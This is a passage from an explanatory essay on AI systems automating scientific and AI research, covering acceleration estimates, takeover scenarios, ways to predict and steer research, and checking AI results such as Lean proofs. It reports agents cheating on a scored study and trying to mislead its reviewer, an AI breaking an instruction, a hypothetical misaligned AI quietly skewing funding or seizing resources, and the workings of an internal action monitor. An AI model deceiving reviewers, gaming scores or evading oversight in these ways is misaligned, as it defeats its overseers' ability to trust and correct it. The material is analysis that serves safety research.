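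Faster AI research might also do little to speed up other technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could become excellent at tasks with quick, clear results, such as coding and mathematics, while improving slowly in fields where results are slower or harder to judge. This gap matters particularly for a misaligned system, because automatically scored tasks are also the ones where it is easiest to raise the score without doing the work.

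Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a more dramatic result by including other kinds of research. They simulated an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Advances in one sector helped the others, and higher output paid for more research. Together these effects overcame the diminishing returns, and growth in the model became infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible in a real economy, but the result suggests that modest automation across many fields could have a large effect. A misaligned AI would generate less money for research if customers didn't want what it produced.

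### How much of the work AI already does

Companies have begun to publish how much of their own research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. The index rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of cases, it did at least large portions of the work under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

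The index measures who does the work rather than how fast the work goes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For research to go twice as fast, the 90% of work in which Claude plays a large part would have to go 2.25 times as fast. This assumes that each share of the work takes the same share of the time, which may not be true. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for producing such figures, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

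Anthropic also published figures on how it tries to keep supervision from becoming a bottleneck. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. People looked at only about 50 high-priority cases a week. This system is fast and takes little human time, but the figures don't include how many misaligned actions the monitor missed, so we can't work out the useful share from them.

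Outside observers know even less. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that most of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

AI researchers have long been divided over how soon capable AI would speed up technological progress. In a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the typical respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of global technology within two years of AI matching human abilities, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These answers had hardly changed since 2016. The survey predates the systems now doing research at AI companies, but it shows that many researchers expected a long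 delay between capable AI and faster technological progress.

### Spillovers

Research that an AI does for its own purposes can also be useful to people. This is most likely when the result has many uses. Bostrom's sand counter would pursue faster algorithms and cheaper electricity, and people could use both. Its instruments for telling grains of sand apart would probably help far fewer people. PowerCool is a small real example. Its publication broke an instruction, but other participants in the contest could use the method.

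Cunningham and colleagues describe how a larger spillover might happen. An AI system optimizing its score on a narrow test might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning after its release. Either would be useful well beyond the test. Those other uses wouldn't need to be among the system's goals, but someone would have to notice them.

Spillovers can raise the useful share considerably. Suppose only 5% of an AI's research is meant to help people, but a tenth of the remaining 95% turns out to be useful anyway. The useful share is then 14.5%. In the earlier example with AI working alongside people, useful effort rises from 1.45 to about 2.3. But the extra 9.5% reaches people only if the system shares it or they find it themselves.

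### Progress lost to a pause

When a misaligned system causes an incident, people may stop using other systems too. OpenAI's long-running model was still restricted after its pause, and for a time the company lost any further research the model might have done. A worse incident could lead governments to restrict well-behaved systems across the industry.

In the earlier example, with λ at 0.5, a fully aligned AI working alongside people produces 3.2 times as many useful ideas as people alone, while a misaligned one with a useful share of 0.1 produces 1.4 times as many. Losing the aligned AI for a year therefore means losing about 2.2 years' worth of ordinary human progress, which the misaligned AI would need between five and six years to add. So if the misaligned AI causes an incident that shuts down the aligned one for a year, the delay to technology could easily outweigh the gains from its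 discoveries.

Pausing all research by AI slows progress more if human research has shrunk in the meantime. If people have kept their laboratories and skills, they return to their normal rate of progress. If AI has displaced half of human research effort, they fall to about 70% of that rate until they can train new researchers.

How much research a pause would delay also depends on who takes part. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped alone, others would take the lead, and it has proposed a system in which several companies in different countries could slow down or pause together and verify that the others were doing so. A joint pause would delay more research than one company's decision, but it could also make AI systems safer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a sudden jump in capabilities would leave less time to put safeguards in place. A pause could provide some of that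 time, and if people used it to build systems with a higher useful share, technology might be further ahead a few years later than it would have been without the pause.

### Progress after a loss of control

Technology could advance quickly even if a misaligned AI had taken control from people. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment isn't the only thing that matters, but they count an AI takeover among the major dangers of rapid progress. Their case for a century of progress in a decade depends mainly on the amount of research effort, the efficiency of AI and the supply of equipment, all of which a system that had taken control could have.

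Bostrom's account of technological perfection leads to a similar conclusion, since an AI with an open-ended goal would have little reason to stop improving its technology. In his example, looms put weavers out of work but gave other people cheaper cloth. If an AI made paperclips for nobody, there might be no human customers to benefit. Technology would have improved enormously by engineering standards, but almost none of it would be useful to people.

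People could also be worse off than if the technology had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels covering less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could raise energy use a hundredfold. People might choose to stop there, but a paperclip-making AI would have no reason to stop as long as more energy meant more paperclips. It could cover farmland with panels, and people would starve.

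At first, an AI in control would still depend partly on people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect humans to help build the first advanced robots, with AI systems designing the machines and managing the workers. During this period, people might receive wages, medicines and other benefits because the AI needed their labour. The period might be short. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot that replaces manual workers could pay for itself in less than six months, so the owner could use the income to keep doubling the number of robots.

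Growth could then be faster than in any human economy so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions, as a hint of how quickly machines might copy themselves. They don't predict this speed, partly because industry, unlike fruit flies, is subject to property rights and planning approval. An AI that had taken control might not be bound by these constraints.

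Progress could also slow or stop. A struggle for control might destroy chip factories and laboratories that take years to rebuild. Bostrom allows that a machine with no rivals might leave technologies undeveloped, and one with a modest goal would have little reason to continue after achieving that goal. If Deutsch is right about fixed objectives, an AI in control might improve its existing methods for a while and then run out of new explanations, with no independent human scientists left to supply them.

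People might also gain something. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, research effort grows ten-million-fold in a decade, so even if only a thousandth of it served people, they would have 10,000 times as much useful research as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an increase of that size would be enough for a century of progress in a decade, even after allowing for experiments and equipment. But the calculation holds only if people can still build things and decide how to use them. Under a system that had taken control, they could do so only if it left them the land, energy and freedom they needed.

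## How far discoveries can be predicted and directed

People would gain more from a large increase in research if they could steer it, which is easier when they can predict its results. For example, they might delay research likely to produce a weapon until they had a defence against the weapon. But nobody knows what a discovery will be before someone makes it, which limits prediction.

### Popper's argument

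The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no one can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow. If someone could state next year's discovery today, along with the grounds for believing it, they would already have made it. A physicist in 1890 could not have predicted the theory of relativity in full without inventing it. Popper added that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

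The argument applies only to the content of a discovery. People can often predict what kind of discovery is coming. Hairer says mathematicians did so with Navier–Stokes, although nobody could have written out the proof in advance. People can sometimes predict timing too. Chip makers planned around Moore's Law for decades, often before they knew how they would make the later chips. People can also estimate odds. A drug company, for example, expects most of the drugs it tests to fail but doesn't know which ones will.

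Popper's argument also doesn't rule out one researcher anticipating another. Sourati and Evans's program did this by making good guesses about what scientists would report. If an AI system knew, rather than guessed, what people were about to find out, it would already have made the discovery itself. It is harder for people to foresee the discoveries of a more capable AI, because the AI may know things that they don't.

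### Predicting a more capable system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this position *Vingean uncertainty*. He named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out how hard it is to write characters much cleverer than their author. Yudkowsky's usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they could expect it to beat almost anyone, because they knew its goal was to win and it was very good at chess.

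This kind of forecast also works in science when people know what the system is trying to do. If they assign a problem to a capable and obedient system, they can reasonably expect progress without knowing the method. If a system has lasting goals of its own, they may not know what those goals are. Someone who mistook Bostrom's sand counter for a medical researcher would expect it to develop antibiotics, when it would actually develop instruments for studying particles. They could still predict some of its instrumental goals, such as finding faster algorithms.

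Science also differs from chess in that a problem may have no solution of the kind people want. Even a highly capable AI cannot produce a valid proof of a false conjecture. OpenAI allowed for this by assigning agents to both sides of the Navier–Stokes question. Someone who knew how capable the agents were might have expected them to settle the question, but could not have inferred from this what the answer would be.

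In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't consistently predict which specific actions a system more intelligent than any human will take, even if they know its final goal. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent than any human.

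The proof rules out only perfect prediction, and imperfect predictions can still be useful. A person might correctly predict nine out of ten of the system's decisions because most of them are routine. Predicting a decision also doesn't always take as much intelligence as making it, since a less intelligent person might work out in a year what the system decides in a second.

The research decisions that are hardest to foresee are probably the ones that lead to novel knowledge, because anyone who foresaw them would be well on the way to the same discovery. So although people can forbid an AI system from working on known dangers, they can't list every dangerous discovery in advance.

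### Guessing experimental results

It would be useful to know which experiments are likely to succeed, even if nobody can predict a discovery in full. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues tested how well language models and experts could predict results. They took 200 recent abstracts from a neuroscience journal and had experts write a second version of each that changed the result but still made sense. For example, activity in a brain region might fall instead of rising. Language models and 171 neuroscientists then tried to pick the real version.

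The models did not explain their choices. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each version was to a model, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of words or word fragments, and p is the probability the model assigned to each one given those before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The models were right 81% of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were also more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger, so a laboratory could use that difference to judge when to trust them.

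In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues set the harder task of predicting which of two competing AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, would score better on a set of tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after its original training data ended. Twenty-five experts judged some of the pairs about language processing.

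| Task | Human experts | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience results | 63% | 81% |
| AI research on language processing | 49% | 64% |
| AI research, full set of pairs | not tested | 77% |
| AI research, unpublished ideas | not tested | 64% |

The experts did no better than chance, and neither did leading models of the time without the extra training. Judging research ideas therefore seems to be a skill that models can learn from past results and that experienced people may lack. But in both studies, a person had already thought of the ideas, and the model only chose between two. A system that can pick the better of two experiments can save a laboratory time, but it may still be unable to predict what a new field will discover.

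Other programs predict what scientists will find interesting. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes SciMuse, a system that uses a language model to suggest research projects. When 110 research group leaders rated 4,400 of its ideas, nearly a quarter received four or five out of five. The SciMuse team then trained two further programs to predict such ratings. Khosrowi also describes how a team at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist about a way that genes spread between bacteria. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer the team had already found but not published. This is a striking success, but a single case is weak evidence of how often the system is right.

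### Predictions about alien hypotheses

Predictors like these have the least evidence to use when judging an alien hypothesis, because few papers resemble it. Consistent with this worry, the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' system fell from 77% on published ideas to 64% on unpublished ones, some of which an AI system had generated. The two sets may have differed in other ways, and 64% accuracy is still useful. But even unpublished ideas about familiar problems are much closer to past research than an alien hypothesis would be.

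A predictor can also learn a field's mistakes. A program trained to reproduce mathematicians' judgments about the unit distance problem would probably have rated a counterexample unlikely, and a laboratory that relied on it might have ended the search. Khosrowi points out that programs trained on published papers learn what gets funded and noticed as well as what is true. If researchers consider a question boring, such a program will predict that nobody will connect the ideas involved, even if connecting them would be worthwhile.

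Theory can help where past papers are scarce. Sourati and Evans used it to estimate the promise of unfamiliar thermoelectric materials, and Krenn's program used it to explore strange experiments. Such calculations are reliable only where the theory holds, so they are least helpful for discoveries that would overturn it.

Even a good predictor will be wrong about most of the unlikely hypotheses it approves. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 alien hypotheses are true, and that a program judges both true and false ones correctly 80% of the time. It will approve 8 true hypotheses and 198 false ones, so only about 4% of its approvals will be true. That is about four times better than choosing at random and could save a laboratory a great deal of money, but the laboratory would still have to run about 26 experiments for each success. If the program's accuracy were 64%, fewer than 2% of its approvals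 would be true.

### Ways to direct research

People can direct research without predicting its results in detail. The simplest way is to choose the problem, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. This determines the subject of a discovery but not the method. Choosing the problem works less well with a system that has lasting goals, because the system might do the assigned work while using spare computing time for something else.

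People can also choose the objective, although they usually have to settle for a proxy. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) discusses GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searched for new crystals by predicting which would be stable. It proposed 2.2 million, but materials scientists described its output as largely impossible to make and lacking in practical use. The objective directed the search towards stability, which is only one of the things people need from a material.

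A third option is to restrict the fields in which a system may work. For instance, a company could bar its research agents from working on dangerous viruses. But the boundaries between fields rarely match the boundary between safe and harmful knowledge. If Urbina and colleagues' program had been unable to predict toxicity, it would have been harder to use for designing poisons but also worse at avoiding toxic compounds.

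People can also try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). The risk-reducing technologies they describe include ones that make another technology safer, defend against its misuse, or offer similar benefits at less risk. For example, a society might try to develop a fast way of making vaccines before it becomes easy to create new viruses.

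AI could change this order even if it sped up all research equally. Suppose a method for making a dangerous virus takes seven years of research, while a vaccine takes six years of research and two years of trials. The vaccine then arrives one year after the virus. If AI makes all the research ten times faster but can't shorten the trials, the method for making the virus takes 0.7 years and the vaccine takes 2.6, so people are without protection for 1.9 years instead of one. Restoring the original gap would require delaying the virus research by 0.9 years or starting the vaccine work that much sooner.

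The main difficulty is knowing which technologies to delay. Even if Popper's argument is correct, people can recognise broad kinds of danger, but they may misjudge a technology whose uses nobody has discovered yet. Governments and companies would also have to agree on the order in which to develop technologies, and a misaligned system might favour a different one. For example, it might develop robots that make it less dependent on people before it develops better ways for people to inspect AI systems.

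### Automated researchers with a fixed target

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured what AI agents can do as researchers when people choose the target. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

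For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another AI system checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's scores and code.

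The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

c = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is

(c₁ · c₂ · c₃)^(1/3)

A method that scored 0.8 on two tests and zero on the third would have an average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting a test. Any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities was disqualified, so an agent also had nothing to gain by making the model useless.

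For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's performance on a test the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The choice of objective therefore strongly affected whether the research was useful.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could improve their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' best score was also picked from about 150 noisy results, so luck probably raised it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing and a researcher $150, so trying many ideas is much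 more practical with agents.

More detailed direction from people did not help. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs where they had to begin with one of the human ideas and in another 30 where they chose for themselves. The experiment did not test whether agents could choose a worthwhile goal, because people had selected the faults and the tests in both cases. The results suggest that once people have defined success well, they can let the agents choose how to achieve it.

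The agents' methods were often conventional. For the fault of agreeing with users, 98% of them belonged to one family already prominent in the literature. Chen and colleagues tried to change this for two faults by accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for agreeing with users and from 42 to 66 for seeking power, and the new winners performed at least as well on the target tests as the old ones. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on agreeing with users. People can therefore direct a system towards less familiar ideas, but not all of those ideas will be improvements.

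A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They say that the agents were not strongly trying to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on reward might manipulate the scoring itself.

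This research is differential technology development, because it speeds up work on AI safety. Chen and colleagues worry that the advantage may not last. Agents can't work towards a test for a fault nobody has noticed, and some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. AI abilities could improve faster than AI safety simply because they are easier to measure.

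### An AI that predicts without pursuing goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, want to direct research by building Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. A paper on their proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggests three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and helping people build more capable AI safely.

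*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes using software to rewrite most texts as records of who said what before training an AI on them. "This drug cures malaria" would become "this article's author claimed that this drug cures malaria". Only measurements, proofs and similar evidence would count as facts. The AI would then have to consider, as one possible explanation for the claim, that the drug really works. This is meant to stop the AI from adopting goals it finds in human writing. If someone wrote "I must not be switched off", the AI would learn something about that person instead of learning to say the same thing.

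The central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence. It aims for the answer that Bayes' rule would give:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(h) is how likely the hypothesis was before the data. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help, such as a proof outline. The Predictor evaluates these statements and uses them to improve its estimate.

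The Predictor would train only on a fixed set of data, so training would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. This matters because a forecast can make itself true. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true could therefore learn to cause events that are easy to predict.

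Separate software decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm H is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, and withholds the answer when

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

where logit p means log(p/(1 − p)), and α is a limit that people set. If releasing an answer raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference would be about 0.7. The software would withhold the answer if α were 0.5 and release it if α were 1.

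The paper's main safety result is that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among equally accurate ones before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training does not reward such errors. But they can't calculate either number in practice, and a single hidden goal could produce thousands of coordinated errors. The result is therefore only as convincing as the argument that training would not create such a goal.

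A scientist has to choose experiments, run them and decide what to do next, which a system that only answers questions can't do. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people, or software that people can inspect, could do the choosing. The software might list possible experiments, ask the Predictor what each would probably show, and pick the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. The Predictor would supply the knowledge, and the goal would be written down where people could read it.

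This reply shows that research is possible without putting goals into the Predictor. However, a Predictor combined with software that chooses experiments may act as an agent, and the paper's guarantees do not cover agents built this way. Barnett and Gillen would expect the software for a project as large as curing cancer to need much of the flexible planning that makes agents dangerous. The proposal also rules out training the Predictor by rewarding it for successful research, which may be an effective way to make it good at research.

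Thais and colleagues argue that even a machine that always predicted correctly would not be doing science by itself, because science also aims to understand why things happen and to raise new questions. Bengio and colleagues partly address this objection with the Explainer, which would give reasons that people can examine, but people would still have to decide which questions were worth asking.

The design could help find what people overlook. It would treat accepted theories as claims that scientists have made, so it could give a high probability to a rival theory that fitted the measurements better. This is still a prediction, because nobody has built the system, and the paper does not include a finished method for rewriting the training texts.

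### Machines that set the agenda

People could also let AI choose the research questions. Khosrowi examines systems that predict future discoveries or recommend research projects, and argues that they do more than predict, because they change what gets discovered if scientists follow their advice. They could speed up worthwhile research that people would have done anyway, open up worthwhile projects that people would have missed, or spare people worthless ones. But they could also lead scientists into worthless projects or away from good ones.

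It is hard to measure which of these effects dominates. Researchers usually test such a system on past discoveries, which it could not have influenced. Once scientists use it, its accuracy becomes harder to interpret. Suppose it names ten promising topics and eight of them soon produce many papers. The system may have identified good topics, or funders may have paid for research on them because the system recommended them. Telling the difference requires knowing what scientists would have studied without the advice. Khosrowi suggests using simulations and experiments to find out.

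Developers also tend to assume too readily that research is good because it is likely to happen. A topic may be likely to grow because it has rich funders and well-connected researchers, and recommending it for that reason would reinforce the advantages it already has. An alien hypothesis is likewise not worth pursuing just because it has been neglected. Khosrowi argues that these systems need a separate standard for which research is worthwhile, and that their developers have not supplied one.

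According to Khosrowi, having people decide what matters and machines find the best way to achieve it often fails, because people discover what they value as research proceeds. For example, researchers noticed many of the ethical problems with machine learning, such as bias, only after they had begun to build the systems, so a goal fixed at the start would have left these problems out. Scientists competing for publications may also follow a system's recommendations without thinking much about the values behind them.

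A misaligned AI that advises a funding agency could redirect research without breaking any rules. Bostrom's sand counter, an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand, could rank particle imaging slightly above antibiotics each year and give plausible reasons. Reviewers might accept each decision and notice the pattern only after antibiotics research had fallen behind. Agencies could reduce this risk by comparing recommendations from several independently built systems and reserving some money for projects that none of them recommends.

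### What direction costs

Every constraint that excludes harm also excludes some discoveries, because harmful findings are themselves knowledge and some have good uses. A fast method for factoring numbers, for example, would be an important mathematical result but would also threaten encryption. People also can't know exactly what a line of research will find, so they have to block research by subject or method, which blocks some harmless work too.

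Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed projects would lead to serious harm. A screening system that catches 90% of the harmful projects and wrongly rejects 5% of the others would stop 18 harmful projects and 49 harmless ones. A stricter system might catch 19 of the harmful projects but reject 30% of the others, or 294. It would reject 245 more harmless projects to stop one more harmful one. This could be a good trade-off if that project would have caused a pandemic, but a poor one if it would have damaged a single machine.

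Some constraints do little to hinder discovery. The tokamak AI succeeded without the coils that had put the machine at risk. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, which might have been an easy way to improve the scores, but they still made progress on every fault. A constraint hinders discovery least when there are several routes to the same result and people know which one is dangerous.

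Safety limits are likely to hold back unfamiliar research the most. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the system is more likely to withhold an answer when it is uncertain whether the answer could cause harm. This is sensible, but uncertainty will often be greatest where there is least past evidence, as with alien hypotheses. Human reviewers have a similar reason to reject projects whose consequences they can't judge. People could still make some discoveries in these areas by allowing small experiments in secure laboratories and relaxing the limits as they learned more, although each experiment would take time and some could still go wrong.

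## Whether the results can be checked

People can't predict exactly what an AI system will discover, but they can check its results before relying on them. This is possible largely because checking a discovery often takes much less ability than making it, although that depends on the field and on whether the system is trying to get false results through.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

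Suppose someone wants two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. If they try dividing by each prime number in order, they need 23 divisions to find that 83 works. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the two numbers, or why, so a correct answer from a misaligned AI system would be as easy to confirm as one from a trusted person.

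Some claims are harder to check. For example, 8,053 is prime, and the obvious way to check this is to repeat the whole search for factors, dividing it by each of the 24 primes below its square root. It is generally easier to check that something exists or works than to check that nothing will go wrong. A chemist might find out in an afternoon whether a catalyst speeds up a reaction, but no single experiment can show that a drug has no harmful side effects.

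### How hard checking is in different fields

The table lists five kinds of result, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Kind of result | How people check it | Typical time | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step | Seconds | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Code with tests | They run the tests | Seconds to hours | Cases that the tests leave out |
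| Laboratory result | They repeat the experiment | Weeks or months | Faulty samples and wrong interpretations |
| Long-run effect | They wait, or rely on early signs | Years | Harm that appears later still |
| Importance | Experts judge it | No fixed limit | Whatever the experts undervalue |

Bisht and colleagues argue that autonomous research gets harder as it becomes slower and more expensive to find out that an idea is wrong. In mathematics, a program can confirm a formal proof or identify the faulty step within seconds. The search for solid electrolytes, which would carry charge inside a new kind of battery, is close to the opposite extreme. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and researchers then have to interpret their measurements. High conductivity, for instance, may come from the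 shape of the sample rather than the material. Experienced researchers learn to recognise such false results but rarely write down how.

Alien hypotheses are especially hard to check this way, because scientists interpret experiments using existing theory, and a true result that contradicts that theory looks very much like a mistake. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman observed a pattern with five-fold symmetry, which no ordinary crystal could produce according to accepted theory. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, until they recognised a new class of crystals whose structure never exactly repeats. Shechtman received a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011.

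Importance is at the bottom of the table because no experiment can determine whether a result is important. Bisht and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, which means measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. An AI system could keep finding electrolytes that conduct better when manufacturers mainly need one they can produce cheaply and recycle. Every measurement could be correct and the research still be of little use, so people can't work out how much of an AI system's research is useful just by counting its true results.

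### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean provides the strongest check in the table. Someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows Lean's rules. The proof also must not use the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap to fill in later, or add an axiom that assumes the result. If the proof meets these conditions, the statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions.

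A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so an AI trying to mislead people could get an invalid proof accepted only by finding a fault in the kernel itself. People could then skip hundreds of pages of argument and read only the statement and the definitions it relies on.

People would have to read the statement and its definitions very carefully, because Lean can't check whether the statement is the one they meant. Suppose an AI system has to prove that a control program will never let a reactor overheat. If its definition of "overheat" starts at 10,000 degrees instead of 1,000, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong temperature.

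A real dispute of this kind followed an OpenAI announcement on 26 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind modern particle physics, "exists", meaning that it has a sound mathematical footing. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they decided whether it was correct. They later released the Lean code and then the manuscript.

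A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the prize problem's official description explicitly excludes the kind of existence OpenAI proved. Roughly, a proof of that kind shows that a series of approximations must lead to some limit, but not that the limit behaves as the theory should. The follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, adds that the committee's assessments mostly checked whether the Lean code matched the written claims. It also points out that OpenAI presented a theory as completing the Standard Model, physicists' account of the known particles, although the theory lacks the Higgs field, which the model needs to explain why particles have mass. The blogger is openly hostile to OpenAI, but readers can compare the official wording with the result. If the objection is right, the announcement is misleading even if the Lean proof is flawless.

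### When the written proof differs from the checked one

Lean also doesn't check the paper that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with a false proof of a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claims that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who knew only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

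Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In the paper, OpenAI claims to control one quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another, but the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the bounds in the paper and the code differ, as do the arguments for them. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

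The mismatch barely weakens the case that the theorem is true, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn its method may not be reading the argument the computer checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it for every program. Their result concerns a method that must work on every possible text, however ambiguous, so it doesn't prevent specialists from comparing a particular paper with its code. But it suggests that people can't expect an automatic translator to replace that comparison.

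### Whether a correct result is new

A valid proof may also repeat what people already know. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom's website had listed the problems as "open" because he personally didn't know of a solution. The search was still useful.

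This problem remains even when results have formal proofs. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model produced a Lean proof for each one. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean didn't have those papers to compare the proofs with, so people had to notice the similarity.

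### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 was a much larger test of people's ability to check mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. They include claims about some of the best-known questions in mathematics and computer science. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

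OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company revised 14 more, with changes including repaired proofs and corrected statements. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

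The withdrawals show how mistakes spread when results build on one another. If a paper relies on five unchecked results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 77% (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The paper's own argument could add more mistakes.

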